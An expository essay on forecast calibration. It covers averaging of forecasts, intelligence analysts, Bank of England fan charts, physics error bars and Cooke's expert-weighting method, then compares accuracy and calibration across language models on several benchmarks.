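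### Why averaging changes calibration

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two analysts each receive a different piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Each analyst says 80%, so the average of their forecasts is also 80%. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who saw both would multiply the odds by 16 and say 94%. The average is lower because it doesn't add the second analyst's evidence to the first's.

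The table shows the results over many such events if each analyst's evidence points the right way 80% of the time.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Average of the two | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Both pieces of evidence combined | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Each analyst is perfectly calibrated, but their average is underconfident, because events with an average forecast of 80% happen 94% of the time. The average still has a better Brier score than either analyst. By averaging forecasts, an institution can therefore become more skilled but worse calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated.

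*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) gives a second reason why average forecasts end up too close to 50%. Probabilities cannot go above 100%, so random errors in a high forecast have more room to lower it than to raise it. If three people who should all say 95% instead say 75%, 95% and 99%, their average is about 90%. Using the median, which is still 95%, avoids this problem but not the one caused by forecasters having separate evidence.

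Averaging can also improve calibration when the members are overconfident, because their disagreement widens the averaged distribution. If forecasters each give a probability distribution for next year's inflation, the variance of the average is the mean of their variances plus the variance of their best guesses. Two forecasters with best guesses of 2% and 5%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, produce an average with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If both guess 2%, the average still has a standard deviation of 1 point and is as overconfident as they are.

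An institution can correct an underconfident average by moving it away from 50%. Satopää (2014) cites a study in which this improved averaged forecasts of international events. How far to move the average depends on how much evidence the members share. If two analysts start at 50% and each move to 80% after reading the same report, their combined forecast should be 80%. It should be about 94% if they relied on independent evidence. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) examine when institutions should instead make an average less extreme in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*.

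### Intelligence forecasts

Most intelligence agencies do not track their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin (2021), *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, so few know how well calibrated they are. An exception is a Canadian government unit that briefs senior officials on foreign affairs. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines internal reports that 15 of its analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, which the unit left out of the finished reports. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts later determined what had happened, and 1,514 forecasts had clear outcomes.

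The forecasts had excellent resolution. About 94% were on the correct side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074. They explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 20% for the best foxes in Tetlock's study of political experts.

The analysts' calibration was good but not perfect. The reliability term was 0.016, so their stated probabilities were typically about 13 points from the observed frequencies. Most of this error was underconfidence, which averaged 7.6 points. They could tell likely events from unlikely ones better than their probabilities implied.

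Senior analysts had better resolution than junior ones. Given one event that happened and one that did not, senior analysts would have rated the first more likely about 95% of the time, and junior analysts 91%. But the two groups did not differ reliably in underconfidence, so greater skill did not bring better calibration here. Both findings come from only 15 analysts. Seven counted as senior, two of them for only part of the period, so one or two unusually good analysts could have produced the difference in resolution.

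In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned against comparing these results with Tetlock's earlier ones. Almost all (96%) of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, whereas the overconfidence in Tetlock's study was worst for long-range forecasts, often of five years or more. Over half of the Canadian forecasts were also almost perfect, so many of the questions may have been easy. The best teams in the US forecasting tournament achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods.

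In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined 2,013 forecasts that used phrases such as "likely", which they converted into numbers. They again found very good calibration and resolution, with some underconfidence, and no evidence that the good results came mainly from easy topics. However, a unit that lets researchers score its forecasts may not be typical. An earlier study of US intelligence analysts found a small but consistent tendency towards overconfidence.

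### Accountability or habit?

Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts cautious, because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and officials, while Tetlock's experts knew their answers would stay anonymous. Laboratory evidence gives this some support, since people who had to justify their predictions about others' personalities were less overconfident. The Canadian analysts were also more underconfident about important questions than less important ones, and about hard questions than easy ones. The difference by difficulty is the reverse of the hard–easy effect, so easy questions alone cannot explain their underconfidence.

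Fear of blame could also lead analysts to exaggerate the probability of disasters. Tetlock and Mellers note that failing to predict a major event usually brings more criticism than a false alarm. The Canadian analysts did not exaggerate probabilities in general, since their average forecast was within one point of the rate at which the events happened. But some of the events were things not happening, such as a president not winning re-election, so the analysts could have exaggerated their warnings without raising the average.

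Managers reviewed every forecast, and other experts often commented on them. If these discussions in effect averaged people's probabilities, they could have produced underconfidence by themselves. Mandel and Barnes found that calibration was best when they raised the odds of each forecast to the power of 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. In the example of two analysts with independent evidence, the right power is 2, which is almost the same. But the analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, which would have been more common if reviewers had often settled disagreements by averaging. The study has no record of the forecasts before review, so the effect of review can't be separated from the analysts' own caution.

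A later experiment casts doubt on accountability as the main cause. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of cities before and after a commercial calibration course. They expected overconfidence before the course because nobody would hold the analysts accountable for their answers. But the analysts were underconfident on true-or-false questions, as people often are when they get about 80% right. They were badly overconfident when they gave 90% ranges for the same kind of fact. If accountability at work had taught them general caution, their ranges should have been wide as well.

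The two results concern different judgments, so accountability may still affect forecasts about wars and elections. But the experiment shows that intelligence analysts can be underconfident without accountability, and that the same people can make opposite errors when the form of the question changes.

### What the analysts learned from a calibration course

The online course took three to four hours. It included six practice tests with feedback and taught two techniques for checking confidence. In the first, a person chooses between betting that their answer is right and spinning a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence. In the second, they assume their answer is wrong and try to explain why.

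The course greatly improved the analysts' ranges but made their true-or-false answers more underconfident. Kelly and Mandel's averages imply that the 90% ranges contained the true population roughly 36% to 48% of the time before the course and 64% to 76% afterwards. Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. This average overstates how well calibrated the analysts became, because the ranges were still too narrow and the underconfidence in the true-or-false answers offset that error.

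Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other, as would be expected if they had become better at judging what they knew. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course mainly taught people to be less confident, which Fischhoff had feared calibration training in general would do. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone would not obviously explain why the analysts became less confident on both tasks.

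This course could therefore worsen the forecasts of an agency that is already underconfident. Correcting the forecasts afterwards may work better. When Mandel and Barnes moved the Canadian forecasts away from 50%, the typical calibration error fell from about 13 points to 4. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose its size, so it would probably improve new forecasts less. A simpler version that used only values on the unit's own scale worked almost as well, but it turned every 90% into certainty. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own records before adopting the correction.

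### Central bank fan charts

The Bank of England's fan charts are among the best-known ranges issued by an institution. They show a central forecast for inflation or economic growth, surrounded by shaded bands that indicate how likely different outcomes are. The Bank based the width of the bands on its past forecast errors, and its Monetary Policy Committee could adjust the width by judgement.

This procedure avoids the main mistake of the finance executives, who gave ranges about a third as wide as the historical record justified. But Kenneth Wallis's *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, the first evaluation of the early fan charts, found that they "fan out too quickly", meaning their ranges widened too much at longer horizons. Individual US economists tend to be overconfident at those horizons, at least about growth. The Bank's use of past errors may explain the difference,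 but the studies cover different countries and periods, so they cannot isolate that cause.

The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) found that outcomes were broadly consistent with the bands at most horizons. But it had only six years of data, too little to say much about forecasts two years ahead.

The inflation of 2021–2023 was a much harder test. Inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates that energy prices, which rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, explain about half of that error, and that other global factors explain most of the rest. The table gives the typical size of the Bank's inflation forecast errors, in percentage points.

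| Forecast horizon | 2015–2019 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| One year | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Two years | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Three years | 0.5 | 4.8 |

Ranges based on past errors are too narrow when the future is much less predictable than the past. If a forecaster had set 90% ranges for inflation a year ahead using only the errors from 2015–2019, those ranges would, by the hit-rate formula, have contained actual inflation about 21% of the time in 2022–2025. This is not the hit rate of the Bank's own charts, because the Bank did not set their width from those five years alone.

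The Bank forecast inflation at least as well as others did, but it still made large errors when a shock surprised nearly everyone. Over 2015–2025, two standard statistical models made errors 10% to 20% larger than the Bank's when forecasting inflation a year ahead, and outside forecasters did no better than the Bank. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the recent errors.

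After 2022, the Bank repeatedly underestimated medium-term inflation and wages, even though it had seen its earlier misses. According to the Bank's report, this persistence is harder to explain than the peak. But the report evaluates only central forecasts, so it cannot show how much of the later inflation fell outside the forecast ranges.

In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) tested the ranges themselves, using three versions of a test that checks calibration at several forecast horizons together. Three of the seven researchers work at the Bank. The inflation charts passed all three versions of the test, even though the data include the surge. The growth charts failed two, although their near-term ranges were well calibrated. A statistical model that the researchers built for comparison passed all three for inflation but failed all three for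 growth.

Passing such a test means only that the data do not clearly contradict good calibration. The charts extend up to three years ahead, and the study's two decades contain only about seven separate three-year periods. One inflation surge in that time is consistent with both good calibration and ranges that are somewhat too narrow.

In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank's methods after the surge in inflation. He recommended eliminating the fan charts and making more use of scenarios, according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*. Millard (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, argues that charts based on past errors are still useful, and that forecasters can use surveys of uncertainty to adjust the charts'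 width. But he found no convincing way to decide how far a chart should lean towards higher or lower outcomes.

The Bank of England also gets more feedback on its ranges than most individual forecasters. In a 2015 response to an evaluation of its forecasts, the Bank wrote that its Monetary Policy Committee regularly compares outcomes with the fan charts. This may have helped its calibration, but the Bank adopted feedback, formal review and ranges based on past errors together, so it is unclear from its record how much each contributed.

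### Error bars in physics

Physicists publish measurements with a stated uncertainty, and later experiments often show how large the error was. In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4, as the value for the speed of light. The modern value is 299,792, so the error was about four times the stated uncertainty.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined historical measurements of physical constants and the values recommended for them. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, and compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find in individual judgments.

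Experimenters may understate their uncertainty because some errors don't show up when they repeat a measurement. They can estimate random error by seeing how much the results vary, but this won't reveal a systematic error, such as a miscalibrated instrument making every reading too high by the same amount. They have to judge how large systematic errors might be, and if they leave out the ones nobody has thought of, the stated uncertainty will be too small. People who estimate commuting times make a similar mistake when they don't allow for what they don't know.

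David Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from fields including medicine, nuclear physics and particle physics. Bailey compared measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by its stated uncertainty. If the uncertainties were right and errors followed a normal distribution, a difference of five standard deviations or more would occur about once in 1.7 million comparisons. In some fields, such differences were up to 100,000 times as common, or about one in 17.

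Most of the measurements may still have had reasonable error bars, because a few serious mistakes can produce many extreme differences. Bailey also found that medical researchers generally judged their uncertainties about as well as physicists did, even though physics is often seen as the more exact science.

Scientists are technically skilled, and peers review their work before publication, so neither skill nor review is enough to prevent overprecision. Incentives may contribute, because a precise result is more impressive than a vague one. Researchers may also check a surprising result more carefully than one that agrees with the accepted value, which would let an early error persist. But the records contain only the published numbers, so they cannot show whether researchers honestly underestimated their errors or felt pressure to report small ones.

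### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Governments and companies sometimes need estimates that nobody can check in time, such as the chance that a dam will fail. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test the experts first. Each expert estimates several quantities from their field whose values the researchers know, or will soon know, but the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they judge to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high.

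These three values divide the possible answers into four parts. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. If *pᵢ* are these expected shares and *sᵢ* are the actual shares over *N* questions, the method calculates

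2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

This number is zero if the shares match perfectly. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a number at least this large by chance. The table gives the score for ten questions, assuming the hits are split evenly around the middle value and the misses evenly between the two ends.

| True values inside the 90% range | Calibration score |
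|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.002 |

The score measures the strength of the evidence against good calibration, not the size of the error. An expert with a hit rate of 60% scores 0.10 on 10 questions but 0.006 on 20. Scores from panels with different numbers of questions are therefore not directly comparable.

A separate information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat distribution over a wide range of possible answers. It prevents experts from earning a large weight by giving very wide ranges. The method weights each expert by the product of the two scores, and can give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does because it usually varies much more between experts.

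Shi-Woei Lin and Vicki Bier (2008), in *A Study of Expert Overconfidence*, analysed roughly 5,000 of these 90% ranges from Cooke's collection of studies. They found overconfidence overall, but its extent varied considerably between studies and between experts. This is good evidence that professionals in many fields give ranges that are too narrow, but it cannot show the effect of expertise because there were no novices for comparison.

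Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke tested whether giving more weight to the better-scoring experts improves a panel's estimates in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). When they used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies. That comparison favours performance weighting, so they also set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting then beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

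The equally weighted panels were better calibrated on the new questions, but the performance-weighted panels scored higher overall because their distributions were about twice as informative. Equal weighting keeps all the disagreements between experts, which widens the combined distribution and offsets some of their overconfidence. An organisation that cares most about avoiding surprises might reasonably prefer equal weighting, even though it includes the weaker experts.

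Testing experts is a better way to judge their performance than relying on their reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do best, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did. The Canadian intelligence study found that senior analysts did better, but it measured seniority mainly by years in the unit, not by what colleagues thought of them.

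Cooke's method avoids the problem by weighting experts by their test answers instead of their status. But experts may score well for different reasons. One may know the field unusually well, another may have learned from years of feedback to give wide ranges, and a third may be cautious because an employer will see the answers. To separate these causes, researchers could first match experts on the accuracy of their best guesses, then randomly assign some to receive feedback, some to justify their ranges to a reviewer and some to do neither.

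## Accuracy and calibration across language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to generate text by training on large amounts of it. Researchers can give dozens of models the same questions, which makes skill and calibration easier to compare across models than across human experts. If skill predicts calibration, models that get more answers right should also have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. The size of that gap depends partly on how researchers measure a model's confidence.

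### How to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a probability with each answer, much as psychologists ask people to do. This works with any model.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities inside the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probability of "C" at the point where the model must answer. Many companies do not let outsiders see these numbers.

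Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so their answers can vary. If seven out of ten answers agree, researchers can treat that as 70% confidence in that answer.

These methods can give different results for the same answer, and none of them directly measures the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model's training data often wrongly called Sydney the capital of Australia. The model might answer "Sydney" nine times out of ten, give that token a probability of 97%, and state a confidence of 80%. The first number measures how stable the answer is, and the second measures how likely the word is to follow the text so far. The third is generated text, so it partly reflects how people write about being sure.

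Token probabilities are especially hard to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. As Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the reasoning may already end with "the answer should be C". The probability of "C" as the next token is then very high, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

Some methods combine a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one in which the model states its confidence as "0." followed by a digit, and researchers average the values of all ten possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. If 8 and 9 each have a 50% probability, the result is 0.90, because the method counts an 8 as 0.85 and a 9 as 0.95.

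How well calibrated a model appears can depend heavily on how its confidence is measured. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (November 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in seven models on a multiple-choice test. In African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two were about equal. The gap between the methods in African languages remained on questions where both produced the same answer, but it was small on a second test. Michael and colleagues tested three models on English questions and found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

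*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that models also show confidence through behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer. Anthropic reports that when its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1 cannot look anything up, it declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. This does not show that its calibration changed, because two equally well-calibrated models would differ in the same way if one answered whenever it was at least 50% confident and the other only when it was at least 70% confident.

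### Fifteen models on private questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) covers newer models than most calibration studies do, although the leading companies have since released stronger ones. It tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which were kept private so that they could not end up in training data. A quarter of the questions were calculations, a quarter were about what happens to moving objects, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence. The table shows some of the results.

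| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
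| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ranked models by Brier score and so considered Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated. But its lead disappears when the scores are rounded to three decimals, and the Brier score reflects skill as well as calibration. GPT-5 at standard effort had the lowest expected calibration error, but its advantage over Gemini was only about as large as the variation between Gemini's runs.

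Pairs of similarly accurate models give clearer evidence that accuracy doesn't determine calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 at low effort both got about 75% right, but Opus 4.5 had almost twice GPT-5's ECE. Gemini 2.5 Pro had twice the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with about the same accuracy.

Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time. This is weak evidence of poor calibration, because the Brier score's uncertainty term depends on how often each model is right. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had stated 69.4% for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall and still scored 0.212, worse than random guessing. The same calculation gives 0.247 for a model with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy, but Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so its accuracy alone doesn't explain its score.

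Larger models generally had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same company and generation. GPT-5 also scored better at standard or high reasoning effort than at low effort. Part of this advantage came from skill rather than calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a worse ECE (0.141 against 0.110), and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly worse ECE than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

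Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. On the unanswerable ones, the strongest models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often. Perhaps the wrong options people invent are slightly less plausible than the truth, which would help a model guess.

The human tester had the lowest ECE, but this was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. Some models refused to quote copyrighted books, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, refused or gave an unreadable answer almost 19% of the time.

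### Confidence and difficulty

In a May 2026 study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. As with people, the size and even the direction of the gap depended on the questions. The table gives averages across the 11 models for four of the sets.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
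|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| True-or-false general knowledge | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| Science | 96% | 91% | −5 points |

The models were slightly more confident on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, although they got far fewer of the puzzles right. This pattern is known as the hard–easy effect, and noise in confidence ratings can produce it without any other cause. All of the overconfidence on the puzzles came from seven of the eleven models, which were 78% confident on average but only 37% correct. The other four each solved at least 95% of the puzzles.

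The researchers analysed only questions that every model had answered in a readable format, which reduced the puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The results therefore exclude some of the cases where models most openly expressed doubt.

Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, a task that varies difficulty without changing the subject. It gives a model a person's sex and current age, such as 25. The model predicts the person's age at death and gives the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables show the share of such people who die within that range, which is the true probability. Even the best possible predictions would fall within the range only 56.8% of the time on average, because people of the same sex and current age die at different ages.

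The researchers compared five reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, with six chat models.

| | Success rate | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |

Both groups guessed ages almost as well as possible, but the chat models had four times the calibration error. This is the study's clearest case of similar skill with very different calibration.

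The errors again followed the hard–easy pattern. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

Chat models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much less than reasoning models did. A model that always gave the same confidence would become one point more overconfident for each point the best possible success rate fell. For Claude Haiku 3, the rise was almost exactly one point, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. The rise averaged 0.73 points for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models.

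Memorisation might explain some of the reasoning models' success, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used another AI model to check the written reasoning for recalled figures. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. These two Claude models still had a lower ECE than every chat model, so memorisation does not fully explain the result. But the chat group also included older and smaller models, so the difference may not come from reasoning alone.

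### When accuracy catches up with confidence

Calibration can improve with skill even if a model's confidence never changes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, August 2026) showed this in 11 models small enough to run on a laptop, with between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models answered school science questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. On both tests, every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%. The table shows five models from the Qwen2.5 family on the science questions.

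| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 |

The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy had risen towards their confidence, which was already high. They were no more cautious than the smaller models.

If a model's accuracy keeps rising while its confidence stays the same, its calibration should improve until accuracy matches confidence, then get worse. A model that always states 90% confidence has an expected calibration error of 0.40 when it is right half the time, zero when it is right 90% of the time, and 0.09 when it is right 99% of the time, because it is then underconfident.

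In Michael and colleagues' results, OpenAI's o3 stated an average confidence of 82% or 83% on the general knowledge, science and logic questions, but it answered 86%, 98% and 97% of them correctly, respectively. Its ECE was 0.04 on general knowledge, the lowest of the 11 models, but 0.15 on science, the highest. Every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident on the science and reading questions.

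A model can avoid this problem by giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. Shen's models could barely do this. Gemma3-12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 51% of the time, counting ties as half. The best result for any model on either test was 66%.

Shen also showed how to improve calibration without adding skill. He fitted a simple formula to each model's stated confidence on 200 questions with known answers, then applied it to new questions. On science questions, the smallest Qwen model's ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.022, about the same as the largest model's uncorrected ECE, but the small model still got only a third of the questions right. As with relabelled weather forecasts, the correction cannot help anyone separate right answers from wrong ones.

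This limits how the corrected confidence can be used. Shen looked for a confidence cut-off above which a user could accept a model's answers and be 95% sure that the error rate was at most 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a cut-off, and none did when the maximum error rate was 10%.

### Forecasts of real events

AI systems now forecast real events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. A one-point lead means giving the actual outcome a probability about 1% higher, such as 80.8% instead of 80%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, roughly the difference between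 73% and 60%.

This score rewards calibration and resolution together, so near-equal scores do not show that the bots and the professionals were equally well calibrated.

The bots' calibration also depends on how people build them. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning builders average several forecasts, correct the results statistically and limit extreme probabilities. Good calibration in such a bot is therefore not evidence that its language model is well calibrated.

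ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead. By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, according to its announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticised the comparison for this reason, though the company has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

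Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Dominus (2026) points out that forecasters in the test see this price. By August, 442 of them had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it. *Foresight Arena* (2026), another benchmark, notes that prices in busy markets are usually close to calibrated, so any advantage over them is small. A system with no forecasting skill could be well calibrated on these questions by copying the price.

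Direct measurements of calibration are less common. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Halawi and colleagues built AI systems that were nearly as well calibrated as human crowds on five forecasting platforms. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches of a tournament played after their training. They agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and their accuracies were within three points of one another. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. The study also measured calibration, betting profits and whether each model could identify its own errors, and found that doing well on one of these did not mean doing well on the others.

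A single tournament has too few matches to measure calibration precisely. If the favoured result happened in about 60% of 104 matches, luck could move that figure by about nine points in either direction. Small differences in overconfidence between the models could therefore be due to chance, particularly since they nearly always backed the same side.

AI systems that forecast well on standard questions may not do so on other kinds. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that researchers still need to learn how well AI systems handle less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), an experienced forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that AI systems are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, though this is an impression rather than a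 measurement.

### The correlation across models

The table gives the correlation between accuracy and calibration error across models, calculated from published results. A correlation near −1 means that more accurate models had consistently lower calibration error, and a correlation near zero means there was no relationship. All the figures use the models' stated confidence.

| Questions | Models | Average accuracy | Correlation between accuracy and ECE |
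|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (Shen) | 11 | 47% | −0.96 |
| Logic puzzles (Michael) | 11 | 59% | −0.93 |
| School science (Shen) | 11 | 64% | −0.98 |
| Private questions (ffrench-Constant) | 15 | 70% | −0.79 |
| General knowledge (Michael) | 11 | 82% | −0.58 |
| Reading comprehension (Michael) | 11 | 94% | −0.08 |
| Science (Michael) | 11 | 96% | +0.09 |

More accurate models were much better calibrated on hard questions, but not on easy ones. Most models are overconfident on hard questions, so higher accuracy brings them closer to their stated confidence. On easy questions, most are already underconfident, and higher accuracy widens the gap. The models' accuracies also differ less on the easiest questions, which tends to weaken any correlation between accuracy and calibration.

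A few models can change these correlations a lot. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation on general knowledge falls from −0.58 to −0.32. Among the nine models that got more than 70% of the private questions right, the correlation is only −0.26. The models are also not fully independent, since three of the 15 in that test were the same version of GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. Nor can the correlations show that accuracy causes calibration, because the more accurate models also differ from the others in their training.

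How researchers obtain a model's confidence also affects the results. After Shen's correction, the correlation on school science shrank from −0.98 to −0.15, although the models' accuracy did not change. In the African-language study, switching from token probabilities to stated confidence raised ECE by 0.13, which is more than the difference in ECE between Claude Opus 4.6 and the much less accurate Claude Sonnet 4 on the private questions. ECE rose for six of the seven models but not the other, so the choice of method could also change which models look best calibrated. Michael and colleagues could get token probabilities for only three of their 11 models, none of them a reasoning model, so it is unclear whether the same correlations would appear with token probabilities.

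## Whether the evidence on human experts carries over to AI

Experiments that change how a single model is trained can show more about what causes good calibration than comparisons across models. They also test the best argument for expecting capable AI to avoid human experts' overconfidence.

### The argument from capability to calibration

During pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model receives a penalty of −ln(*q*) for each token in the training text, where *q* is the probability it gave to that token. This penalty is the logarithmic score, which, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule and so rewards calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied models that Anthropic had pretrained on 850 billion tokens, and no human expert gets feedback on that scale.

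The next step in the argument is that self-knowledge is part of capability. Judging whether an answer is right is a task like any other, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a system that improves at most tasks should also improve at judging its own answers.

Early evidence supported this. Kadavath and colleagues compared four models ranging from 0.8 billion to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases and better at judging whether their own answers were right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on medical exam questions. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

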